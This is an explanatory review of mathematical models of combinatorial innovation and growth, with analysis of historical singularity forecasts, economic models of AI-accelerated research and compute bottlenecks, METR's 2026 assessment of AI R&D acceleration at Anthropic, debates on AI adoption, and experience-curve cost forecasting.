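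Cortês and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a future version of their equation in which the number of inventors limits testing. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023) presents a related model with a ceiling on the number of items and a stock of resources that innovation uses up. When resources regrow quickly, the number of items follows a long plateau and then rises sharply. At half that rate, items and resources rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey. When resources regrow even more slowly, innovation surges briefly and then collapses. The rule for combining items is the same in all three cases. Andrecut chose the parameters to illustrate these possibilities, so we can't use the model to predict which one to expect.

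Old inventions may also stop being used as components even if they still exist. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) adds this ageing to a combinatorial model, and in some cases the ageing prevents the blow-up.

Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds it puzzling that combinatorics has almost no effect on the growth rate in Weitzman's model. He offers another way to reconcile the rapid increase in possible combinations with steady growth, by considering the quality of the best combination instead of the number of combinations. Suppose that quality follows an exponential distribution, in which each extra unit of quality makes a combination rarer by the same factor. The best of n random draws then improves only as the logarithm of n. M components allow about 2^M combinations, and the logarithm of 2^M is proportional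 to M. So even if people could test every combination, the quality of the best one would rise only in proportion to the number of components, while the number of combinations would rise exponentially.

### Two centuries of patents

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues looked for combination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners use about 161,000 codes to label the technologies that make each invention new. When the patent office adds a code, it also reclassifies older patents, so the labels are consistent over time. Nearly half of all patents had only one code in the nineteenth century, compared with about 12% by the end of the period.

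Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and distinct combinations of codes all grew exponentially. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept pace with patents:

ΔC = 0.6 ΔP

Here ΔC is the number of new combinations and ΔP is the number of new patents. About 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and the rest reused an old one. Youn and colleagues found that this ratio stayed roughly constant for almost two hundred years.

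This is good evidence that invention works largely by combination, but it is also evidence against a combinatorial explosion. In the TAP equation, each success becomes a new building block. In the patent record, combinations multiplied while the stock of building blocks barely grew, which breaks that feedback loop. The number of patents also grew exponentially, with no sign of a blow-up, even though most patents combined several technologies. If the two-scale model applied directly to patents, combinations should have come to dominate long ago.

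A shortage of combinations doesn't explain the steady pace. Youn and colleagues estimate that the possible combinations vastly outnumber those that inventors have used, and that the gap is widening because patents now combine more technology codes on average. Yet inventors reuse old combinations far more often than they would if they chose at random. They also tend to combine related technologies. Even in the patent for recombinant DNA, an obvious breakthrough, 20 of the 24 codes belonged to a single class of technology. We would expect this pattern if testing takes substantial resources and inventors concentrate on combinations that are likely to work.

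But the codes are an imperfect measure of building blocks. An improved battery can make new products possible without giving examiners reason to add a code, so the record may understate how much inventions contribute to later ones. The number of patents also depends on law, fees and business strategy.

### Fitting the Industrial Revolution

Koppl and colleagues applied the TAP equation to world economic output from AD 1 to 2015. They allow combinations of up to four goods and use the number of kinds of goods, M, as the level of technology in a standard formula:

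Y = M × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is the stock of capital and L is population. With suitable parameters, output stays almost flat for centuries and then turns sharply upward, much as real output did. Before the Industrial Revolution, average world income ranged between about 450 and 700 dollars a year (in 1990 prices), and by 2008 it was over 7,600 dollars.

The team calls its explanation deflationary because it needs no special cause such as English institutions or Calvinism. In this explanation, people tinkered, their chance of success stayed constant, and a takeoff was certain to happen somewhere. Rulers who seized inventors' goods could delay the takeoff by lowering the chance of success, but could not prevent it.

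The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The model has nine parameters, and population comes from historical estimates, so the more than fortyfold rise in L is an input. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman point out that a much simpler process gives the same shape if the rate of innovation was low and constant for a long time and then rose within a century or two. Koppl and colleagues want to explain takeoff without a special cause like that, and we can't tell from the curve alone which account is right. Takeoff is certain in their model because they assume that net changes in variety are always gains. In the version with a separate extinction rate, a society that loses techniques faster than it finds new ones never takes off.

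### How combination leads to hyperbolic growth

If growth is exponential, each doubling takes the same time. If it is hyperbolic, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve becomes infinite at a finite date. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive such curves from the TAP equation. The simplest case keeps only pairs. There are about N²/2 pairs among N items, so in continuous time

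dN/dt = νN²

where ν is a constant that includes the factor of one half. The solution is

N(t) = 1 / (1/N₀ − νt)

which becomes infinite when t = 1/(νN₀). If the model includes combinations of every size, N itself rises only slowly for most of the time, but the rate at which new items appear is hyperbolic.

Bellina and colleagues use the pair version for world population on the grounds that reproduction involves pairs. This isn't convincing, because people don't have more children when they have more potential partners. A better reason for the N² term is that larger populations produce more ideas, which let them feed more people. Total output needs a slightly different equation. If it grows in proportion to output times population, and population is proportional to the square root of output, then output rises as 1/(t* − t)², where t* is the date of the singularity.

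These curves fit history very closely. The extremely simple model in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population and output. But any smooth, steeply rising curve with the right endpoints will score well on that measure, and several mechanisms lead to the same formula. The data also stop in 1973, and according to *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation* (LePoire, 2023), population left the hyperbolic trend in the early 1970s.

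### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in the journal Science in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. With an exponent so close to 1, population doubles whenever the time left until the singularity halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that this meant a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

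The choice of a day was a joke. As the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, it was von Foerster's birthday, and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years. The curve was a serious piece of statistics, though, and the date has now passed. Here is how it compares with rounded figures for actual population:

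| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the singularity were due in 2032, at the late end of that margin, the formula would give more than 30 billion people today, but there are a little over 8 billion.

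Accounts of when the curve failed range from the 1960s to the 1990s because some refer to the growth rate and others to the number of people. The curve required the growth rate to keep rising, but the rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and fell below the curve's in the 1970s. By then rapid growth had put the population well ahead of the curve, which took about twenty years to catch up. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds the population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the forecast and doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern tells Gibbs that the forecast began to lose accuracy around 1993. Someone who checked only the totals would therefore have thought the forecast was succeeding for two decades after the growth pattern behind it had changed.

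Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. Shendruk puts today's birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. As Koppl and colleagues describe it, extra income sped up population growth in poor societies but slowed it once incomes were high enough. The technological progress that had sustained the acceleration therefore helped to end it, without any shortage of food or space.

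Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the original paper as tongue-in-cheek and argues that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population in check. The original paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population constant. But the equation contained no such limit, so it could not show when one would take effect. Bellina and colleagues make the same criticism of singularity models in general. They add that the infinity comes from treating time and quantities as continuous, and that the corresponding step-by-step models stay finite and can continue past the supposed date of the singularity.

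Fitted singularity dates are also unstable. Bellina and colleagues mention a curve for income per person that became infinite in 2005. They also cite a 1960 passage which says that Charlemagne could have predicted the 2026 date with an error of 300 years, and Napoleon with an error of 30. They misread these errors as how far ahead each ruler would have expected the singularity. The shrinking errors show that successive fits were converging on 2026, but nothing happened then, so convergence did not guarantee a correct prediction.

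### Lists of milestones

Some claims of a coming singularity rely on lists of great events. Bellina and colleagues use a list of 27, from Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil, that begins with the formation of the Milky Way and ends with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Another, from Alexander Panov, has 20 events and begins with the origin of life. (Both mix human inventions with major evolutionary transitions.) The rate of events per year follows

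2.054 / (2029 − t) for the first list, and 1.886 / (2027 − t) for the second.

Compilers of such lists can choose events to fit the curve, but a list can also fit it without any cheating. We know the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so a historian might well include about the same number of events for each tenfold stretch of time before the present. The Modis–Kurzweil list comes close to this, with three events between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, three between 10,000 and 100,000, four between 100,000 and a million, two between one and ten million, and three between ten and a hundred million. Any list with this spacing has a rate proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is about the time when the historian is writing, so it will seem to point to a singularity close to the historian's own lifetime.

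Real acceleration and a fading historical record would both produce this spacing, so we can't use the lists to tell them apart. The agreement between 2027 and 2029 adds little evidence, since both lists were compiled at almost the same time. A better test would be whether lists compiled in 1800 or 1900 put the singularity in the twenty-first century or near their own time.

The milestones are loosely defined. Radio, electricity, cars and aviation share one, while techniques for starting a fire have their own. In the version that Bellina and colleagues print, the structure of DNA and the transistor belong to a milestone dated fifty years before 2020, but they date from 1953 and 1947. An error of about twenty years is negligible for milestones as old as the dinosaurs, but it matters for a curve that becomes infinite in 2029. LePoire, who is sympathetic to this kind of history, acknowledges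 that the events are often ill-defined and the records partial, and asks whether there is any way to disprove a hypothesis under such uncertainty. It is also unclear what the combinatorial model means here, because nobody has explained how milestones such as the first flowering plants and the invention of zero could combine.

### What cheap testing by AI would change

If AI systems let people try a hundred times as many combinations for the same money, α in the TAP equation would be higher. With two starting items, raising α from 0.01% to 1% brings the blow-up forward from step 7,800 to step 85, but the curve keeps the same shape. In the two-scale model, a hundredfold increase in α has a smaller effect, moving the blow-up from around step 210 to around step 160, because most of the wait is spent building up the stock of items through modification.

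In the version with limited testing, a single hundredfold rise in testing capacity, R, makes invention a hundred times faster, provided enough untested combinations remain. Growth becomes explosive only if R keeps rising more than in proportion to the number of inventions, M. That was difficult while testing depended on human researchers, because richer societies stopped having more children. AI could remove this obstacle, because a society can turn income into computers much faster than into trained adults, and some inventions would themselves be better or cheaper testers. If both effects are strong enough, R can outpace M, and the feedback that broke down for population could start again. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research would help show how strong these effects are.

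Other quantities in these models would change much less. Arthur and Polak's program could check thousands of logic circuits because each test was a calculation, but a drug trial or a test of metal fatigue takes time in the physical world. If a tenth of the total testing time can't be shortened, making the rest instant would speed up testing only tenfold. Faster testing also doesn't remove the need to decide what is worth keeping, which Arthur and Polak had to specify in advance.

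Faster testing also wouldn't create more good combinations than already exist. If quality follows an exponential distribution, testing a hundred times as many random combinations raises the expected quality of the best one by about 4.6 times the average quality of a single combination. Each further hundredfold increase adds the same amount. AI could do better by predicting which combinations are promising, as Hewlett-Packard's researchers did for the inkjet printer. That would raise s, the share of tests that succeed, which can't exceed one.

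## How do computing power, data, algorithms and people interact in AI development?

When inventors can't test every combination, progress depends on how fast their capacity for testing grows. In AI research, that capacity depends on chips to run experiments, data to train models, algorithms that use both well, and researchers' time to think. If AI systems take over the thinking while the number of chips stays fixed, research might keep accelerating, or it might stall for lack of experiments. The outcome depends largely on how well thinking can replace experiments, and the available estimates of that disagree completely.

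### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages and a company that minimizes its costs responds by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. If the company hardly changes the mix, σ is close to 0.

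A standard formula for research output is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is computing power, L is research labour, and the two halves give them equal weight. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into F = √(KL), a case that economists call Cobb-Douglas. If K and L both start at 1 and only L grows, output rises from 1 to the following values:

| σ | Relationship | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
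|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strict complements | 1 | 1 |
| 0.61 | Complements | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 4.6 | 35 |
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 |

With strict complements, ten times as much labour produces nothing extra, because the new researchers have no computers to test their ideas on. The weight given to each input matters as well as σ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a Cobb-Douglas formula for research in general and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, since labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. With that weight, ten times as much labour would raise output fivefold.

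The rows differ most when labour keeps growing, because output has a ceiling only if σ is below 1. At σ = 0.61, even unlimited labour would only triple output.

### How algorithms and data stretch computing power

An algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers therefore often multiply algorithmic efficiency by the amount of hardware and call the product effective compute. The two factors are not independent, however, because some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The experiments account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all of it except a factor of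 about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Someone who trained only small models would have gained far less from the same algorithmic improvements.

Data can complement a model's size or substitute for it. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that many large language models had been trained on too little text for their size, so adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without adding text was a poor use of computing power. In a comparison recounted in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026), people preferred the answers of an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For following instructions, human feedback made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

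The value of σ depends on which inputs we compare, for what task and at what scale, so no single value describes AI development.

### When AI does the research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress in algorithms with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort from the formula above, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

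Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L eventually grows in proportion to A, and the extra researchers improve A further. Whitfill and Wu hold the number of chips fixed and derive the conditions under which this loop ends in a blow-up. Here they are for equal weights, with an example in which φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8:

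| σ | Condition for a blow-up | Time for each doubling of A in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Eventually 13% shorter than the last |
| Exactly 1 | φ + λ/2 > 1 | Eventually 15% longer |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Eventually 52% longer |

When σ is above 1, research effort grows as fast as A, and dA/dt in the example is proportional to A^1.2. Each doubling of A then takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first. The equation for pairs of inventions, dN/dt = νN², has the same form with a larger exponent.

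When σ is below 1, research effort cannot grow past a limit, so the loop can speed up only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

For substitutes, we can rewrite the condition as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio is the return to research effort, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If it is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Tadepalli lists published central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. By these figures, the loop would weaken in chess and speed up in language models, but most of the uncertainty ranges include 1.

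### Is computing power the bottleneck?

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. During this period, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they estimate σ at 2.58, which means computing power and labour are strong substitutes.

But the models were growing too, and an experiment on a larger model needs more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements. If research labour rises tenfold and computing power stays fixed, output would rise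 between four- and fivefold in the first version (with the table's equal weights) and not at all in the second.

The data can't show which version is right. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of what they used for training, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, although that number is the main input in the second version. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate also depends on the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of computing is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main one, although 0.89 is below the threshold that matters and the main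 estimate is above it.

The practical question behind the statistics is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would use. A fixed ratio like this doesn't change the conditions for a blow-up. But if AI researchers keep getting better at such predictions, they could ease the computing bottleneck without new chips.

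Tadepalli leaves out experiments and asks whether AI can supply enough research labour. Most earlier models assume that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative model separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing).

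AI's capability and efficiency both have to improve. If AI can do half of all research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, even unlimited AI labour would raise total research capacity only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. But if capability rises and efficiency doesn't, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less.

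In this model, a blow-up requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, based mainly on how fast the computing power needed for a fixed test score has fallen. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete and an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks. Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, the return on efficiency exceeded 1 in 56% of runs, the return on capability in 85%, and both in 49%.

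Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right, the feedback loop would fade even in simulations where both returns are above 1.

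### What changes when investment can respond

Holding the number of chips fixed makes sense over a few months, but companies can build more over several years. *GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, models this longer process. It is an integrated assessment model, which joins separate models of technology and the economy so that each affects the other. The first part links computing power and algorithms to AI development. The second determines how much work AI automates. The third is a growth model in which ideas get harder to find, people choose how much to invest, and rapid expansion costs extra.

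These parts also form a loop through the wider economy. Automation raises economic output, some of that output pays for chips and research, and better AI automates more work. A shortage of computing power can be temporary, because it gives investors a reason to build more. Tasks that AI can't yet do are harder to overcome. GATE's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, according to Tadepalli, so the remaining human tasks limit total output however cheap the automated ones become.

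*GATE* is a tool for comparing scenarios. Users can change the parameters in an online version and see how the results change, but the results depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, including σ.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Direct evidence on the loop comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In August 2026 the company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to its internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

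METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the ratio were near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

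The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Scripps News simplified the finding in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and much research has no clear criteria for success.

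METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If we apply this share to the estimate of 1.9, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had still more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling research labour would raise output by only 41% in the Cobb-Douglas formula unless computing power grew too.

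METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public can't check this evidence, but the evaluators could publish their main conclusions and disclose which ones relied on redacted material. They add that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

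*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Outsiders can therefore examine the trend in benchmark scores but not the evidence on whether it can continue.

The trend alone fits two explanations. AI tools may have given research a one-off boost, after which progress continues at the new speed. Or each generation of models may speed up the next, as in the feedback loop. Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, so its results don't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips. If progress kept speeding up while computing power grew no faster than before, that would be evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

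The estimate has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, judged that the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

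### Adoption is a separate dimension

Better AI changes little outside the laboratory until people use it. In AI as Normal Technology (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did for electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They also had to redesign the building, reorganize the flow of work and retrain staff, and the productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be most cautious about adopting AI where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases.

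Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology (2025) that AI is already spreading faster than this, because people start using it without waiting for their institutions. Leopold Aschenbrenner had suggested another reason AI could spread quickly in Situational Awareness (2024). A company has to rearrange its work to use a chatbot, but an AI system that can do a remote employee's whole job could join the company much as a new employee does.

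A 2025 survey by MIT's NANDA project, which Baciak and colleagues cite, gives some support to each side. Individuals had adopted AI quickly, with about 90% of employees using AI tools of their own, but about 95% of companies' AI pilot projects had no measurable effect on profit. The figures are too old to be much of a guide to today's more capable systems, and we can't infer from them whether companies' delay in profiting from AI will last for years or decades.

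Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories. It is weak for AI research itself, because AI companies can use their own models as soon as they are ready, and their engineers already know how to work with them. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore compatible with the acceleration that METR found. But AI companies need money for chips, and much of it comes from customers or from investors who expect customers. If adoption falls short of expectations for long enough, these companies will be able to buy less computing power.

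### A fitness with four dimensions

Baciak and colleagues try to put capability and adoption into a single model. They argue that AI develops by punctuated equilibrium, a pattern from evolutionary biology in which rapid shifts interrupt long periods of little change. Selection, in their account, acts on a fitness with four dimensions:

F = w_C·C + w_T·T + w_A·A + w_S·S

C is capability, T is the trust of institutions, A is affordability and S is sovereignty, which covers compliance with local requirements such as those on data and language. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the user. A European financial institution might put 0.35 on trust and 0.30 on sovereignty, while a Silicon Valley startup might put 0.45 on capability and 0.30 on affordability.

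Baciak and colleagues then specify how each dimension depends on a model's size. In their model, capability rises slowly with size, following a known power law, and affordability falls because large models cost more to run. Trust falls exponentially because, they argue, larger models are harder to audit and have more unexpected abilities. They then derive an "Institutional Scaling Law", in which fitness peaks at a certain size and declines beyond it. They put the peak at about 140 billion parameters for the startup, 45 billion for a regulated European institution and 23 billion for an emerging economy with little money.

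If the assumptions hold, different users will want different models. But both the fall in trust and its exponential shape are assumptions. *The Institutional Scaling Law* (Baciak and Cellucci, 2026), a companion paper with the same equations, doesn't measure the fall either. Large models may be harder to audit, but if they make fewer mistakes, users could trust them more.

Even if its assumptions hold, the formula doesn't guarantee a lasting decline in fitness. Once trust is close to zero, it can barely fall further, while capability keeps rising slowly. If running costs are proportional to size, fitness eventually starts to rise again. Baciak and colleagues list sovereignty among the reasons for the decline, but it doesn't depend on size in the formula, so it can't directly lower fitness as models grow.

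Adding the dimensions also makes them perfect substitutes, so enough capability or affordability can make up for having no trust. That may suit a startup, but a bank can't use a model its regulator forbids, however capable or cheap it is. For the bank, compliance and capability are close to strict complements, and a formula that used the lowest score instead of the sum could favour quite different models.

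If each new setting in which AI is used brings a small chance of an incident that destroys trust, the chance of avoiding every such incident shrinks exponentially with the number of settings. Baciak and colleagues apply this to ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users in 2025. With a one-in-a-million chance per user, the formula gives a trust level of e^(−700), which is effectively zero. That many people would probably not have kept using a product they didn't trust at all. The formula leaves out that trust can recover and that most incidents damage it only slightly.

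The evidence for punctuated equilibrium is also thin. Baciak and colleagues point to a benchmark index that rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 16 a year afterwards. The index did accelerate, but biologists use "punctuated equilibrium" for change that follows near-stasis, and the index was already rising substantially before April 2024.

Although Baciak and colleagues write of proof, they acknowledge several limits. They concede that evolutionary metaphors are imperfect because people design technology deliberately, that the boundaries between their eras are a matter of judgement, and that other theories might explain the same observations. They leave measuring the weights and trust to future work. They also claim that teams of small specialised models can outperform one large general model in many institutions. Their main example of such teamwork is Claude Code, Anthropic's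 programming agent, but they acknowledge that it runs on one of the largest models available. The example therefore shows the value of giving a model good tools and organising its work, but doesn't test the claim about small models.

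## How well do evolutionary models forecast technology, and AI in particular?

Most of the models described so far explain events that happened before the model was written. The best-tested forecasts come from much simpler formulas that extend the past trend in a technology's cost. Researchers test these formulas with hindcasts, which use only the data up to some past year to forecast later years whose outcomes are already known. The formulas do fairly well for technologies that are already getting cheaper. Applying them to AI is harder, partly because nobody has a good unit for what AI can do.

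### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936, Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Researchers later found this pattern, known as an experience curve, in many other products. As a formula, Wright's law is

c = a × x^(−w)

where c is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production, a is a constant, and w measures how strongly cost responds. If w = 0.38, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%.

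Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters now use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

c = c₀ × e^(−mt)

where c₀ is the starting cost, t is time in years and m is the rate of decline.

If Wright's law describes cause and effect, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, whereas if Moore's law is right, the price falls at the same rate however many it buys. One possible reason that more production would lower the price is trial-and-error search through the parts of a design, provided that the number of attempts keeps pace with production.

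When production grows exponentially, however, both laws make the same forecast. Suppose cumulative production is x = x₀e^(gt), where g is its growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = a × x₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with m = wg, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show how closely this holds for solar modules. With g = 0.318 (growth of about 37% a year) and w = 0.380, the product wg is 0.121. Estimating m from the prices alone also gives 0.121, a fall of about 11% a year.

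A good fit to either law is therefore weak evidence about what makes costs fall. Lower prices may even cause higher production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. War production is a better test, because governments order weapons for reasons other than a fall in price. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, which found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

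Researchers continue to find experience curves in new technologies. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, the cost of launching a kilogram into space has fallen by 0.34% for every 1% increase in the total payload ever launched, or about 21% for each doubling. The curve accounts for 79% of the variation in costs, and for 95% since the turn of the century. But these percentages measure how well the curve fits known data, not how well it would have predicted later costs from earlier ones.

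### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind. They collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. For each point in the past, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and measured how far the forecasts missed.

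The study tested six formulas: Wright's law, Moore's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, one based on annual production (which represents economies of scale), one combining annual and cumulative production, and one combining cumulative production with time. Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The formula that combined cumulative production with time fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it from the final comparison. AI forecasts that use many interacting dimensions could have the same problem, because an extra factor nearly always improves the fit to past data but can easily make forecasts worse.

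Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and they grew quickly with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues used solar prices up to 2009 to forecast that residential solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

### How a random walk turns a trend into a range

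The usual way to extend a trend is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs. If this year's cost is far above the line, the forecast assumes that it will soon return. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the current cost instead and treat each year's change as partly random:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift. Shocks accumulate because each year starts where the last one ended.

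A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong for two reasons. First, there will be τ new shocks, which together have variance K²τ. Second, the forecaster has only estimated the drift. An average over m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and any error in it repeats every year, which adds K²τ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Most of the uncertainty comes from new shocks at short horizons, and from not knowing the true rate of improvement once τ is larger than m.

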